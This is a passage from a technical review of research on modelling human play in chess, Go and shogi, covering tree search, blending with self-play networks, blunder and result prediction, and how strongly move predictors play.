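They ran a Monte Carlo tree search of 50 rounds from each position in which a person had to move. At every step along a line of play, the program picks the move *m* with the highest value of

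Q(m) + c · τ(m) · √N / (n(m) + 1)

Here τ(m) is the probability the human-trained network gives to the move, N is the number of times earlier rounds tried any move from this position, and n(m) is the number of times they tried *m*. Q(m) is the average value estimate of the positions reached through *m*, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. An untried move gets the average Q of those already tried. The second term is largest for moves that people often play, and it shrinks each time the search tries them. The search therefore tries likely human moves first and turns to others if the value estimates for those are low. After the last round, each move's share of the rounds becomes its new probability.

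The same human-trained network produces both τ and the value estimates. The search adds no outside knowledge of the game except the rules, and any improvement comes from applying the network to positions further ahead.

The constant *c* sets how closely the search follows the original prediction. Jacob and colleagues use an earlier result by Grill and colleagues, who showed that the final shares π(m) approximately maximise

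Σ π(m) Q(m) − λ Σ τ(m) log(τ(m)/π(m))

where λ is about c/√N. The first sum is larger when good moves get more of the rounds. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, which here acts as a penalty for moving away from the human prediction. With a very large *c* the prediction hardly changes, and with *c* near zero the program always chooses the move with the highest value.

Suppose the network gives move A 60% and move B 40%, and the search estimates that B is better by 0.2 on the value scale, which is ten percentage points of expected score. With N = 49, the formula turns the 60/40 split into 57/43 at c = 10, 53/47 at c = 5, 43/57 at c = 2 and 18/82 at c = 0.5. Lower values of c improve the prediction for a player who would have noticed the difference and worsen it for one who wouldn't.

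The table gives the share of human moves matched at each setting. The last two columns give the searching version's score in 1,000 games against the same network without search, with both sides choosing moves at temperature 1. The chess games used the Maia network for players rated 1900.

| *c* | Chess, 1100 | Chess, 1500 | Chess, 1900 | Go professionals | Score against raw network, chess | Score against raw network, Go |
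|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 57.8% | – | – |
| 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 58.3% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 58.1% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 57.1% | 94.4% | 96.4% |

Search improved prediction accuracy by 1.1 points for players rated 1900 and by 0.7 points for Go professionals. At 1100, the best result was 51.3%, only 0.2 points above the raw network. That gain may not be real, because 51.3% was the best of five settings and each figure has a standard error of about 0.1. When the search was allowed to depart too far from the human prediction, accuracy fell by 3.7 points at 1100 but only 0.8 at 1900.

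Log loss also fell, from 1.476 to 1.465 nats at 1500, from 1.440 to 1.418 at 1900 and from 1.388 to 1.359 in Go, so the benefit extends beyond the top move. Jacob and colleagues computed the probabilities from the formula above instead of counting rounds, because a search of 50 rounds may never try the move that the person played, and counting would then make the loss infinite.

If search stands in for the players' own calculation, it should help most when they have time to calculate. For players rated 1900, it added 0.8 points in three-minute games, 1.7 in ten-minute games and 2.2 in fifteen-minute games with fifteen seconds added per move. For players rated 1500, the gains were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. The samples of slow games are small, with standard errors of up to about half a point, but the trend is fairly clear. Each Maia network also gained more from search when it predicted players rated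 above those it had learned from. So some of the difference between the moves of 1500-rated and 1900-rated players resembles the effect of adding a little search.

### Strength and prediction come apart

A score of 88.0% corresponds to a difference of about 350 rating points, so searching at c = 2 made the program much stronger than the raw network and improved its prediction accuracy by 1.1 points. Lowering c to 0.5 added about another 145 rating points, but accuracy fell by 1.9 points, to below that of the raw network. The raw network's occasional random blunders don't explain the difference in strength, since the searching version still scored 86.1% when both sides played at temperature 0.3.

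Jacob and colleagues also worked on Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which everyone moves at once. There, a related method raised the program's average score against copies of the human-trained network by 40% without changing how well it predicted human moves. A program can therefore become much stronger without getting better at predicting people.

A program can also predict human moves better while playing much worse. Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, trained a network on ranked players' games to score how strong each move looks. Their search gives lower priority to moves whose score is far from that of a chosen rank. In Go, one version of it matched 52.87% of human moves, against 50.35% for an ordinary search. Yet it won at most 6% of its games against a version set to a good amateur rank, while the ordinary search won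 92%. The scores were reasonable in positions from human games, where Chen and colleagues measured prediction, but unreliable for the odd moves that the program's own search considered.

They repaired this by adding random moves to the training data and labelling them as the weakest of all. The repaired version played at roughly the intended levels and still predicted moves slightly better than the ordinary search. Its accuracy was 51.33% in Go and 47.25% in chess, where the ordinary search scored 46.56%. The advantage in chess came from weaker players, whose moves were easier to predict when the search was held back from strong moves. It was 1.2 points for players rated 1000 to 1199, while for those rated 2400 to 2599 the ordinary search was ahead by about half a point, which is within the margin of error. These comparisons don't show what search itself adds, because both programs used it.

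Jacob and colleagues' results at 1900 still somewhat support the premise that predicting players takes more skill than they have, because a stronger predictor did better. But they put the raw Maia network for 1900 hundreds of rating points below the players it imitates, so an extra 350 points may only have brought it up to their level. In that case the experiment shows that a predictor benefits from being as strong as the players, which is a weaker claim than the premise.

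### Blending in a self-play network

Another way to add strength is to combine a human-trained network with a superhuman one. Ogawa, Hsueh and Ikeda did this for shogi in *Improving the Human-Likeness of Game AI's Moves by Combining Multiple Prediction Models* (2023). They divided 760,000 ten-minute games from the site Shogi-Quest into six equal groups by rating. Each group had about a hundredth as many games as each original Maia network was trained on. For the superhuman network, they used DLshogi, an AlphaZero-style program that won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2022.

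For the highest-rated group, DLshogi's network alone matched more moves than any human-trained network. Its log loss was still worse, at 1.67 nats against 1.62, because it gave very low probabilities to many of the moves it failed to predict. The difference was much larger for the lowest-rated group, at 2.05 nats against 1.63.

The blend multiplies the two networks' probabilities, after raising each to a power:

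q(m) ∝ p₁(m)^α · p₂(m)^(1−α)

where p₁ comes from the human-trained network, p₂ comes from the self-play network and α lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying gives either network something close to a veto. If the human-trained network gives move A 60% and B 40%, while the self-play network gives A 2% and B 98%, the blend is 15/85 at α = 0.5. Even at α = 0.9 it is 49/51, enough to change the predicted move.

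With the best value of α, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 54.8% for the lowest-rated group and from 53.0% to 56.7% for the highest. Log loss fell by 0.11 and 0.20 nats, respectively. Ogawa and colleagues also tried blending in DLshogi's choices after a search of 10,000 positions. Search normally makes such a program stronger, but these choices improved the predictions less than the ones the network made without search.

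In 2024 Ogawa and colleagues extended the method to chess, with Leela's network as the partner, and to Go, with KataGo's. They also varied how many human games the predictor was trained on. The weaker and stronger players in the table are rated 1100 and 1900 in chess, ranked 3 kyu (a middling amateur grade) and 6 dan (a strong amateur grade) in Go, and in the lowest and highest sixths by rating in shogi.

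| Human-trained network | Games it learned from | Gain from blending, weaker players | Gain from blending, stronger players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, one rating band | 120,000 | 1.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Chess, all bands | 720,000 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Chess, original Maia | 12 million | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Go, one rank | 120,000 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| Go, many ranks | 720,000 | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Shogi, one group | 120,000 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
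| Shogi, all groups | 720,000 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

In every row, prediction improved more for the stronger players' moves. The best weight for Leela was also larger for stronger players. With the original Maia networks, Leela's share of the exponent was 9% for players rated 1100 and 32% for those rated 1900. The gains shrink as the human-trained network learns from more games, except among strong Go players. At 1900 the gain fell from 3.8 points to 1.1, and at 1100 the remaining 0.2 points is no larger than the margin of error on each score. So the superhuman network supplied some knowledge that a predictor can also learn from more human games.

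Ogawa and colleagues then looked at which predictions the blend had changed. They sampled 8,926 undecided shogi positions from the highest-rated group and had a strong engine evaluate the player's move and the moves the networks predicted. They counted a move as bad if it was at least 500 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) worse than the best of these. In this group, the players' own moves fell short by about 300 centipawns on average.

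The human-trained network's first choice was bad in 1,466 of the positions, about a sixth of the sample. In those positions, the network matched the player's move 32% of the time and the blend matched it 41% of the time. These positions account for 1.5 points of the blend's total gain of 2.2 points. A person could easily have rejected many of the bad moves after a little thought, and DLshogi gave them a low enough probability to remove them from first place.

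This is the same effect that favoured the strong versions of Stockfish. A predictor with gaps in its skill predicts mistakes that the players would not make, and a stronger partner removes those predictions. But a network needs only a 1900-rated player's skill to reject a move that such a player would recognise as bad. None of these experiments included a partner network of about the players' own strength, so they can't show how much of the benefit required a superhuman one.

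The shogi analysis is consistent with the sacrifice example, in which skill beyond the players' own lowered the loss. It also shows that most of the improvement had a simpler source. The remaining 0.7 points came from positions where the human-trained network's first choice was not a serious mistake.

### Added computation and added knowledge

Search makes a predictor stronger by giving the same network more computation, while blending lets it use what another network learned from millions of games against itself. Ogawa and colleagues compared the two methods in Go, starting from the same network trained on human games and choosing the best setting of each method for each rank.

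For 3-kyu players, the kind of search Jacob and colleagues used added nothing, while blending with KataGo's network added 0.9 points. For 6-dan players, search added 0.8 points and blending added 6.0. At least with this predictor, the knowledge in KataGo's network helped far more than the extra computation from search.

The search formula helps to explain why. The network was trained on amateur games, in which difficult moves are rare, so it may give such a move a probability of only 0.1%. With c = 1 and N = 49, the second term for an untried move with that probability is 1 × 0.001 × 7 = 0.007, compared with 0.35 for one with a probability of 5%. Values run from −1 to 1, so a bonus of 0.007 will seldom be enough to get the move examined, however good it is. Even when the search does examine the move, the value estimate comes from a network that learned about such positions from amateur games.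 KataGo's network can give the same move a high probability before any search.

The set-up partly explains the contrast. The human-trained network was small, and a better one might have made the search more useful, as the professional Go network did for Jacob and colleagues. Computation and knowledge are also hard to separate here, because KataGo's network learned to reproduce the results of its own tree searches. Blending therefore draws on a great deal of earlier computation, even though it involves no search at the time of prediction.

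Search is a more relevant test of the argument about latent strength than blending is. Its gains come from a network that learned only from people, so any strength it adds was in some sense available in the network's probabilities and value estimates, given enough computation. The gains from blending show that information from a stronger player would be useful, but not that a network trained on human games acquires that information by itself. A large gain from blending suggests that this network had failed to acquire it.

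### Professionals who study with programs

Professional Go raises a further difficulty because the players may have learned from the programs that now predict their moves. Hsueh and Ikeda blended KataGo's Human SL network with its self-play network and tested the blend on 1,000 professional games from 2012 and 1,000 from 2022, giving Human SL the year of the games as an input. Blending raised accuracy from 55.5% to 56.8% for the 2012 games and from 56.6% to 58.6% for the 2022 games.

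The 1.3-point gain for 2012 can't come from players copying superhuman programs, since no program could beat the best professionals at Go before 2016. KataGo's network must have learned something about good moves that these professionals had found for themselves and that Human SL had not learned.

The gain for 2022 was 0.7 points larger, plausibly because professionals now take many of their openings from AI analysis. Human SL has separate settings for amateur play before and after AlphaZero-style openings became popular, so its developer evidently thought the change large enough to matter. If a player has memorised a sequence that KataGo recommends, KataGo's network will predict those moves well because they came from KataGo. That success is weak evidence about whether prediction requires strength.

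Two other explanations are possible. Human SL may have had fewer games in the newer style to learn from, which would leave more for the self-play network to correct. But Human SL alone predicted the 2022 games better than the 2012 ones, so it was not simply unable to predict the newer style. Professionals may also have become better players, with or without help, and blending helps more with stronger players in every game Ogawa and colleagues tested.

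Hsueh and Ikeda present these figures as preliminary and don't test the explanations. One test would be to see where in the game the extra 0.7 points arise. Memorised openings should produce most of the increase in the first few dozen moves, while a general rise in skill should also show up in middlegame fights. It would also help to know how often KataGo's self-play network, used alone, matches each year's moves.

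### What newer networks leave for search to add

Jacob and colleagues worked with the 2020 Maia networks, which newer predictors have since overtaken. Zhang and colleagues gave Allie, a predictor from 2024, a search in which the number of rounds is proportional to the time the network expects a person to spend on the move. In a comparison by Monroe and colleagues, this search raised Allie's accuracy from 55.7% to 55.9%.

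Allie's gain of 0.2 points from search is not directly comparable to the 1.1 points that search added to Maia at 1900. Allie's test set covers players of all levels in blitz games, and search had helped Maia least with weak players and fast games. Zhang and colleagues also took their search settings from AlphaZero, which was designed to play as strongly as possible. Jacob and colleagues had tried a range of settings and found that the one that predicts best is well short of the one that wins most, so settings chosen for prediction might have given Allie a larger gain.

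Maia-3 then passed both versions of Allie without any search, matching 57.1% of the moves on the same test set. Its 23-million-parameter version reached 56.6%, and its 5-million-parameter version reached 55.4%, just below Allie. One explanation is that a better network learns to recognise in a single pass some of what a weaker one finds only by looking ahead. For instance, a large network may learn to spot a fork that wins a piece in two moves without calculating those moves. That would fit the finding that blending helped less as the network trained on human games was given more of them.

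The improvement could also have little to do with looking ahead. Maia-3 has a different architecture from Allie and learned from more recent games, and it may just be better at predicting which of several reasonable moves a person will choose. The same architecture also helps with playing strength, adding more than 100 rating points in Leela Chess Zero. But the Leela network and Maia-3 learned from different games, so their shared success shows that both tasks benefit from a good way of representing the board. It doesn't show whether Maia-3 became a stronger player as it became a better predictor.

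A more direct test would be to give Maia-3 the kind of search that Jacob and colleagues used and measure the gain at each rating. If the network has learned what search used to add, the gain at 1900 should be well below 1.1 points. The nearest existing evidence comes from Carlson, who added an engine's search results to Maia-3 and gained six points for players rated above 3000. An engine adds outside knowledge as well as computation, and these players are the most likely to have prepared with engines. Even so, the gain is large for the best available predictor, and it suggests that Maia-3 still lacks much of the chess that players at the top of the rating scale know.

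## Predicting mistakes, replies and results

A single accuracy score averages over many routine moves, such as recaptures, that most predictors get right. If predicting games well takes more understanding than the players had, that should show most clearly in predicting their mistakes, their opponents' replies and the results. Players don't foresee their own mistakes, can only guess at their opponents' replies, and don't know the result until the game is over.

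### That a player will err, and which error

Suppose 70% of players in some position recapture a knight, 20% give a check that loses a bishop, and 10% push a pawn, which also loses the bishop. The chance of a mistake is then 30%. A model could learn that figure from similar positions without identifying which moves are mistakes. A move predictor could likewise learn the 70/20/10 split without identifying the check and the pawn push as mistakes.

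If B is the set of bad moves in a position, then

P(error | x) = Σ q(m | x), summed over the moves *m* in B

A move predictor supplies q, and an engine can supply B. The predictor needs to know B only where that improves q, as in the sacrifice example. Forecasting that a player will err is therefore a different skill from naming the error, and a model could have either skill without being able to tell good moves from bad ones.

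### Endgames with known answers

The cleanest evidence on when players make mistakes comes from endgames. Computers have solved all chess positions with few enough pieces by working backwards from the final positions, and a tablebase stores each position's outcome with best play. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase for positions with at most six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so their labels do not depend on an engine's judgement.

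They collected 24.6 million such positions from games between amateurs on the Free Internet Chess Server, and 880,000 from international tournaments. For each one they computed the blunder potential β, which is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 12 of the 20 legal moves throw away the win, β is 0.6. The rate at which players blundered was close to

β / (c − (c − 1)β)

This is the rate for someone who picks moves at random but is *c* times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. The best-fitting *c* was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. The formula gives blunder rates of 9% for the amateurs and 1.5% for the tournament players at β = 0.6, and 38% and 8% at β = 0.9.

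Anderson and colleagues then trained decision trees, which predict by a series of simple tests, to separate blunders from other moves. The player had blundered in half of the amateur positions they used, so guessing would score 50%.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of the position's difficulty | 75% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
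| Time the player had left | 53% |
| All of the above | 75% |

Computing the blunder potential requires the true value of the position after every legal move, and the other measures of difficulty require the same for the opponent's replies. The model therefore used perfect knowledge of the position, which no player has, and that knowledge predicted errors far better than the players' ratings did. An increase of 0.2 in blunder potential affected the error rate more than a difference of 600 rating points did. But the blunder potential is only the proportion of legal moves that lose, so the model could have used it just as well without data on which moves those were.

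Anderson and colleagues also tested people on a version of the task. They showed visitors from two chess forums pairs of positions, with the ratings and clock times, and asked in which one White had blundered. The 720 participants were right 69% of the time, while the model was right 79% of the time on the same kind of pairs. The participants could think about how people play, but they had no tablebase. They also hadn't trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, so the ten-point gap reflects more than the model's better knowledge of the right moves.

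Ratings look less useful in this experiment than they are to a move predictor, which is always given the position and must predict how different players will handle it. Anderson and colleagues trained separate models for 25 positions, in each of which amateurs had blundered more than 500 times. A player's rating alone gave these models 62% accuracy, and adding the time on both clocks raised it to 63%.

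In several common positions, stronger players blundered as often as weaker ones, and in a few they blundered more often. The published examples of this reversal are positions where the player had a forced win and could not lose, so deliberate risk-taking doesn't explain it. Perhaps stronger players had learned a rule of thumb that fails there. Records of many players' choices would show the effects of such a rule, but perfect knowledge of the endgame would not reveal it.

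### Blunders labelled by an engine

Most positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, so McIlroy-Young and colleagues used Stockfish for the blunder-prediction experiment in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They converted its evaluations into winning chances based on how often human players went on to win from each evaluation, rounded to the nearest tenth of a pawn. A move counted as a blunder if it lowered the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. The training set contained 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, and the test set contained 9 million of each.

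A neural network that received only the board reached 67.7% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for the best simpler method. Adding the ratings, the clock times and Stockfish's evaluation of the current position raised the network's accuracy to 71.7%. These inputs were all added at once, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from Stockfish's evaluation.

Neither version was given the best move or the number of losing moves, so the network had to estimate from the board how easily a player could make a mistake. This makes the experiment closer to ordinary move prediction than the endgame study was. However, the training labels included Stockfish's evaluations of more than 450 million moves. A move predictor trained on plain game records would have to learn which moves are mistakes without such evaluations.

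McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tried to predict blunders with their Maia move predictors and report that the specialised networks did far better. This is weak evidence that the small 2020 Maia networks contained little usable knowledge of which moves lose. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, and the specialised networks were trained on exactly this task.

Mistakes are easier to predict for a group of players than for one player, because averaging over players removes some of the chance in each decision. McIlroy-Young and colleagues took positions that had occurred more than ten times and trained networks to predict whether more than 10% of the players had blundered, and the best network was 76.9% accurate. Almost all of these positions come from openings and endgames.

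Predicting which mistake a player will make is harder than predicting a good move. All the move predictors in the 2020 paper tended to be less accurate when the human's move was worse. The Maia networks were almost always more accurate than Leela's at every level of move quality, including blunders. But Leela was bound to do badly on blunders, because a strong self-play network rarely ranks one first.

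The improvement from one human-trained predictor to the next is more informative. Tang and colleagues compared the probabilities that Maia-2 and the older Maia network for 1900-rated players gave to the moves people actually chose. Maia-2 usually gave the higher probability, and its advantage was larger for errors and blunders than for the best moves. Its training didn't label any move as an error. Maia-2 may have learned to identify moves that lose in ways people overlook, or only to identify moves that attract people. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

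### What the player expects of the opponent

A player's choice of move depends partly on the reply the player expects. Suppose that a solid move gives an expected score of 55%. A trap would score 90% if the opponent falls for it and 35% otherwise. If the opponent falls for it with probability *p*, the trap scores

0.90p + 0.35(1 − p)

which is better than 55% when *p* is above 36%. Against a beginner who would fall for it half the time, the trap scores 62.5% and is the better choice. Against an expert who would fall for it one time in ten, it scores only 40.5%.

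To predict whether the player will set the trap, a model needs the player's own estimate of *p*. A player who underestimates opponents will set traps that don't work, and a model that used the true value of *p* would predict those choices badly. This part of the task depends more on knowing what people think of their opponents than on skill at finding the refutation.

The original Maia networks did not use the opponent's rating, but Maia-2, Maia-3 and Otter take both players' ratings as inputs. Tang and colleagues tested how each rating affects Maia-2's predictions by changing one while keeping the other and the position fixed. Changing the player's own rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, compared with at most 6% for the opponent's rating.

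These figures show how sensitive the predictions are, not how much more accurate they become. Tang and colleagues also found that Maia-2 was more accurate than the older networks for 1100 and 1900 at almost every combination of the two players' ratings, but Maia-2 also has a different design and more training data. The ablations by Monroe and colleagues and by Kumar S remove one part of a model to measure its value, but they test other parts, such as the move history.

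The sensitivity test gives a rough upper limit on the gain in accuracy, because two sets of predictions that differ in 6% of positions can't differ in accuracy by more than six percentage points. The true gain is probably far smaller, because some of the changed predictions will be wrong either way. Most online games are also between players with similar ratings, so a player's own rating already gives a good idea of the opponent's.

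The opponent's possible replies can help predict mistakes even if the opponent's identity doesn't. In the endgame study, Anderson and colleagues grouped positions that had the same numbers of legal moves and possible blunders. Within these groups, they predicted errors from the numbers of good and bad replies the opponent would have after each move. Their predictions were 70% accurate on average, and adding both players' ratings and the clock raised this only to 71%.

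In positions where only one move preserved the result, players blundered more often when the blunders were hard for the opponent to punish. This is probably because a player also has trouble foreseeing the replies that refute a move when there are few of them. In these positions, a predictor benefits from seeing a refutation that the player missed and judging how hard it was to find. In positions with only one blunder, however, the relationship was reversed, and Anderson and colleagues could not explain why.

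### Who wins

Neither player chooses the result of a game the way they choose a move, because the result depends on how good the position is and on everything both players do afterwards. Copies of the two players could estimate the result by playing the game out many times, but a network has to predict it in a single pass. Skill at the game seems to help more with this than with predicting moves.

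The best-known evidence comes from AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained entirely by self-play in 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from the KGS Go server (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). They then tested both networks, without search, on professional games.

| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting results |
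|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 days, twice as many blocks of layers | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a win and the result, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Predicting 50% every time would give 0.25. The human-trained network improved on that by 0.043 and the smaller self-play network by 0.073. (A sentence in the paper's main text says that the human-trained network was better at predicting results, but the paper's own table shows the opposite.)

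The self-play networks were worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting who would win. This makes sense if the choice between several good moves depends on taste and habit, while the result depends more on who has the better position.

The comparison was not quite even, though. The human-trained network had learned from amateur games, on which its error was only 0.185, so some of its disadvantage may come from being tested on different players. Silver and colleagues also gave results only a hundredth of the weight of moves when training it, because such networks otherwise tend to memorise the results of individual games. They gave both equal weight when training the self-play networks, which had millions of games to learn from.

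It is also unclear whether the self-play networks judged positions better than the professionals could. Without search, the larger one was rated 3,055 on the paper's scale, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. It became clearly superhuman only with search. The longer training also didn't improve the prediction of results any further, although the larger network did match more moves. The experiment is good evidence that a strong player's judgement helps to predict results, but it doesn't show whether that judgement has to be better than the recorded players' own.

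Even perfect judgement of a position would not show how often people win from it. *Game Intelligence* (2023) points out that engine evaluations are based on the engine playing against itself. People often fail to win with advantages that an engine would convert. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a study of cheating, compared how many points White scored from positions with the same expected score when the players were an engine set to a rating of 1500 and when they were Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520. To allow for the difference, it suggests subtracting about 0.08 from engine-based estimates, so a predicted score of 0.71 becomes 0.63.

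Human results can be uneven even in positions that an engine rates as equal. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish rates within a tenth of a pawn of equality. They occurred about 16 million times in a sample of Lichess games from October 2025. Park compared White's actual score in each position with the score expected from the players' ratings and the time control. The two typically differed by about 1.8 percentage points. Some positions favoured White and others Black, and the side that did worse tended to think longer.

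To check that these differences were not due to chance, Park divided the player accounts into two groups and measured each position in both. Within the same opening family, a position that did one point better than the others in one group did about 0.69 points better in the other group. For the most popular positions, which have the least random error, the figure was 0.94. The pattern also appeared in games from June 2026.

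An engine that rates all these positions as equal misses differences that a network trained on human results could learn. The benefit would be small in these positions, because removing a bias of 1.8 points lowers the squared error by only 0.018², or about 0.0003, whereas the self-play network's advantage in Go was 0.03. Removing a bias of eight points, as in the conversion of advantages, would lower it by 0.0064. The games and players differ too much for an exact comparison, but judging by these figures, a good predictor of human results seems to need mostly sound judgement of positions, with a correction for how people play them.

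The results of human games are also much harder to predict than those of engine games. A small version of Maia-3 predicted the correct result, counting draws, in 62.8% of positions from Lichess blitz games. Monroe and colleagues trained a network of similar design and size on games that Leela had played against itself, and it predicted the result correctly in 89.0% of positions. Strong engines rarely fail to win from a winning position, so the position is a much better guide to the result.

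### Knowledge that no player had

Because results don't depend on anyone's understanding, a large archive can contain knowledge that none of the players had. Suppose that players reach the same position many times, and that those who push a certain pawn score 60% over 10,000 games, while the alternatives score 50%. If every game ends in a win or a loss, the standard error of an average over 10,000 games is

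√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005

or half a percentage point. The pawn push is therefore 20 standard errors above 50%. Even if the figure for the alternatives also comes from only 10,000 games, the difference is 14 standard errors, far too large to be chance.

A player who had pushed the pawn in 50 games could not tell from those games that the move was better, because the standard error would be seven percentage points. The advantage might come from an endgame twenty moves later that opponents tend to misplay, and it would show up in the results even if nobody knew the cause.

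However, the figures don't prove that the push is a better move, because stronger players may choose it more often. By the rating formula, a player should score 60% against an opponent rated 70 points lower. If the players who push the pawn outrate their opponents by 70 points on average, while those who choose the alternatives face equally rated opponents, ratings explain the whole difference. Collecting more games would make the 60% figure more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

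Since game records include ratings, a model can correct for part of the difference in strength between players. If the players who push the pawn are rated only 35 points higher than their opponents on average, their ratings predict a score of 55%. Another five percentage points, or ten standard errors, still need an explanation. Park made this kind of correction, using positions that each occurred about 9,700 times on average.

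But ratings don't capture everything about who chooses a move. People who have studied an opening may play it better than their rating suggests, and they are also the most likely to choose it. Park acknowledges that no analysis of ordinary games can rule this out, and leaves the question to a separate study that assigns players to positions at random.

A model can use the fact that players who push the pawn tend to win to predict results, whatever the reason they win. But the reason affects whether copying the move makes a program stronger. If these players win because they are better prepared, copying the move doesn't help. If they win because opponents at that level misplay the endgame, it helps against similar opponents but perhaps not against strong ones.

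A move predictor can learn how good the pawn push is only through its value estimate. If 5% of players push the pawn, the correct move probability is 5%, however well the push scores. Learning the push's value would also reduce the training loss very little. Even if players pushed the pawn half the time, knowing that it scores 60% rather than 50% would lower the log loss on results by only about 0.005 nats per game. Maia-3 gives results one-tenth weight, which reduces this to 0.0005 nats, while the small version's log loss on moves is about 1.39.

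Most positions also don't have 10,000 results to average. To learn that a move like the pawn push works, a network therefore has to recognise what many different positions have in common.

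## How strongly a move predictor plays

A move predictor outputs only probabilities, so its playing strength depends on how a program chooses moves from them. Depending on the method, the same network can play much better or clearly worse than the people it predicts. Predictors also tend to play better than the weak players they predict and worse than the strong ones.

### One network at two strengths

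Hsueh and Ikeda measured the effect in 2024 with KataGo's Human SL network, set to predict the moves of amateurs at three ranks. Finding enough human opponents would have been difficult, so they used free Go programs of known approximate rank: GNU Go, at about 8 kyu, and Pachi, set to play at 3 kyu and 2 dan. Human SL played 200 games on a full-size board against each program with each way of choosing moves. A player of the intended rank should win about half of them.

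| Rank that Human SL predicted | Opponent | Wins, always taking the most likely move | Wins, sampling at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kyu | GNU Go | 82.5% | 28.0% |
| 3 kyu | Pachi | 97.5% | 38.5% |
| 2 dan | Pachi | 96.0% | 24.5% |

The margins of error are at most seven percentage points, so all six results clearly differ from 50%. By the rating formula, the two ways of choosing moves are about 430 rating points apart at 8 kyu and more than 700 at the other ranks. These conversions are rough because a few games change the rating gap a lot when a result is near 100%.

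The programs' ranks are also approximate, and a program may be easier or harder to beat than a person of the same rank. Both versions of Human SL faced the same opponent in each row of the table, so either problem would shift both win rates in the same direction and wouldn't explain the gap between them.

### How averaging removes mistakes

Hsueh and Ikeda use a simple example to explain why the most likely move is strong. Six players in ten choose a winning move, four choose a losing one, and the network has learned to predict those proportions. A program that plays the most likely move then wins every time, while the average player goes wrong 40% of the time. But if six players in ten choose the losing move, the program always loses.

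The program plays the right move whenever that move is more common than any single mistake, even if most players miss it. For example, if 30% of players find the right move and the other 70% are spread evenly over seven different mistakes, the program is always right. Averaging therefore helps when players make different mistakes, but it hurts when they tend to make the same one.

Suppose that in a share *s* of difficult positions 60% of players find the right move, and in the rest 60% make the same mistake. A typical player is right in

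0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

of the positions, while the most likely move is right in *s* of them. The program does better whenever *s* is above one half. At s = 0.8 it is right 80% of the time and the players 56%, but at s = 0.3 it is right 30% of the time and they are right 46%.

Weak players probably make many mistakes of the first kind, such as leaving a piece undefended or moving in a panic when short of time. A capture that looks good but loses to a hidden reply is more likely to fool most of these players.

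The vote is partly a metaphor, because most positions after the opening occur only once, with only one player's move recorded. The network has to estimate from similar positions what other players would have done. If it fails to detect a detail that calls for different moves in two positions, it wrongly averages players' choices across them.

### Surpassing every player in the records

Playing better than a typical player is easier than playing better than the best player in the records. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when a model can do the latter. (Edwin Zhang, the first author, is not the Zhang who led the work on Allie.)

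Suppose that *k* players have move probabilities f₁ to fₖ, and that each is equally likely to have supplied the recorded move in any position. The lowest log loss then comes from predicting the average of their probabilities, f̄. If r(m) measures how good a move is, a program that samples from f̄ gets an average score of

Σ f̄(m) r(m) = (1/k) Σᵢ Σ fᵢ(m) r(m)

The right-hand side is the average of the players' scores. An average can't exceed its highest value, so under these assumptions a perfect predictor that samples at temperature 1 never surpasses the best player. At a low enough temperature, it surpasses the best player exactly when the most likely moves have a higher average score across positions than the best player's moves.

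Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a move predictor can play better than the players it learned from in two idealised cases. In the first, a single player knows the best move but sometimes plays at random. In the second, several players each play perfectly in one type of position and randomly in the rest.

To test the theory, the researchers trained three networks with 50 million parameters each on Lichess games from January to October 2023. The first network's games included only players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300 and the third's up to 1500. The networks received the games as text, one character at a time, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

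At temperature 0.001, which almost always selects the most likely continuation, the 1000 and 1300 networks both reached a rating of about 1500, but the 1500 network did not surpass the players whose games it was trained on.

The researchers rated the Stockfish levels by having them play the Maia accounts on Lichess, so the ratings give only an indirect comparison with people, through two sets of programs. The first network's lead of nearly 500 points is large enough to allow for considerable error, but the second network's lead of about 200 is less certain.

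Most of the benefit came from relatively few positions. In 100 games by the 1000 network that Stockfish evaluated, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the network's winning chances by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than five points in some positions. The network's agreement with Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This is how averaging would help a player who makes sensible moves for most of a game and then blunders once.

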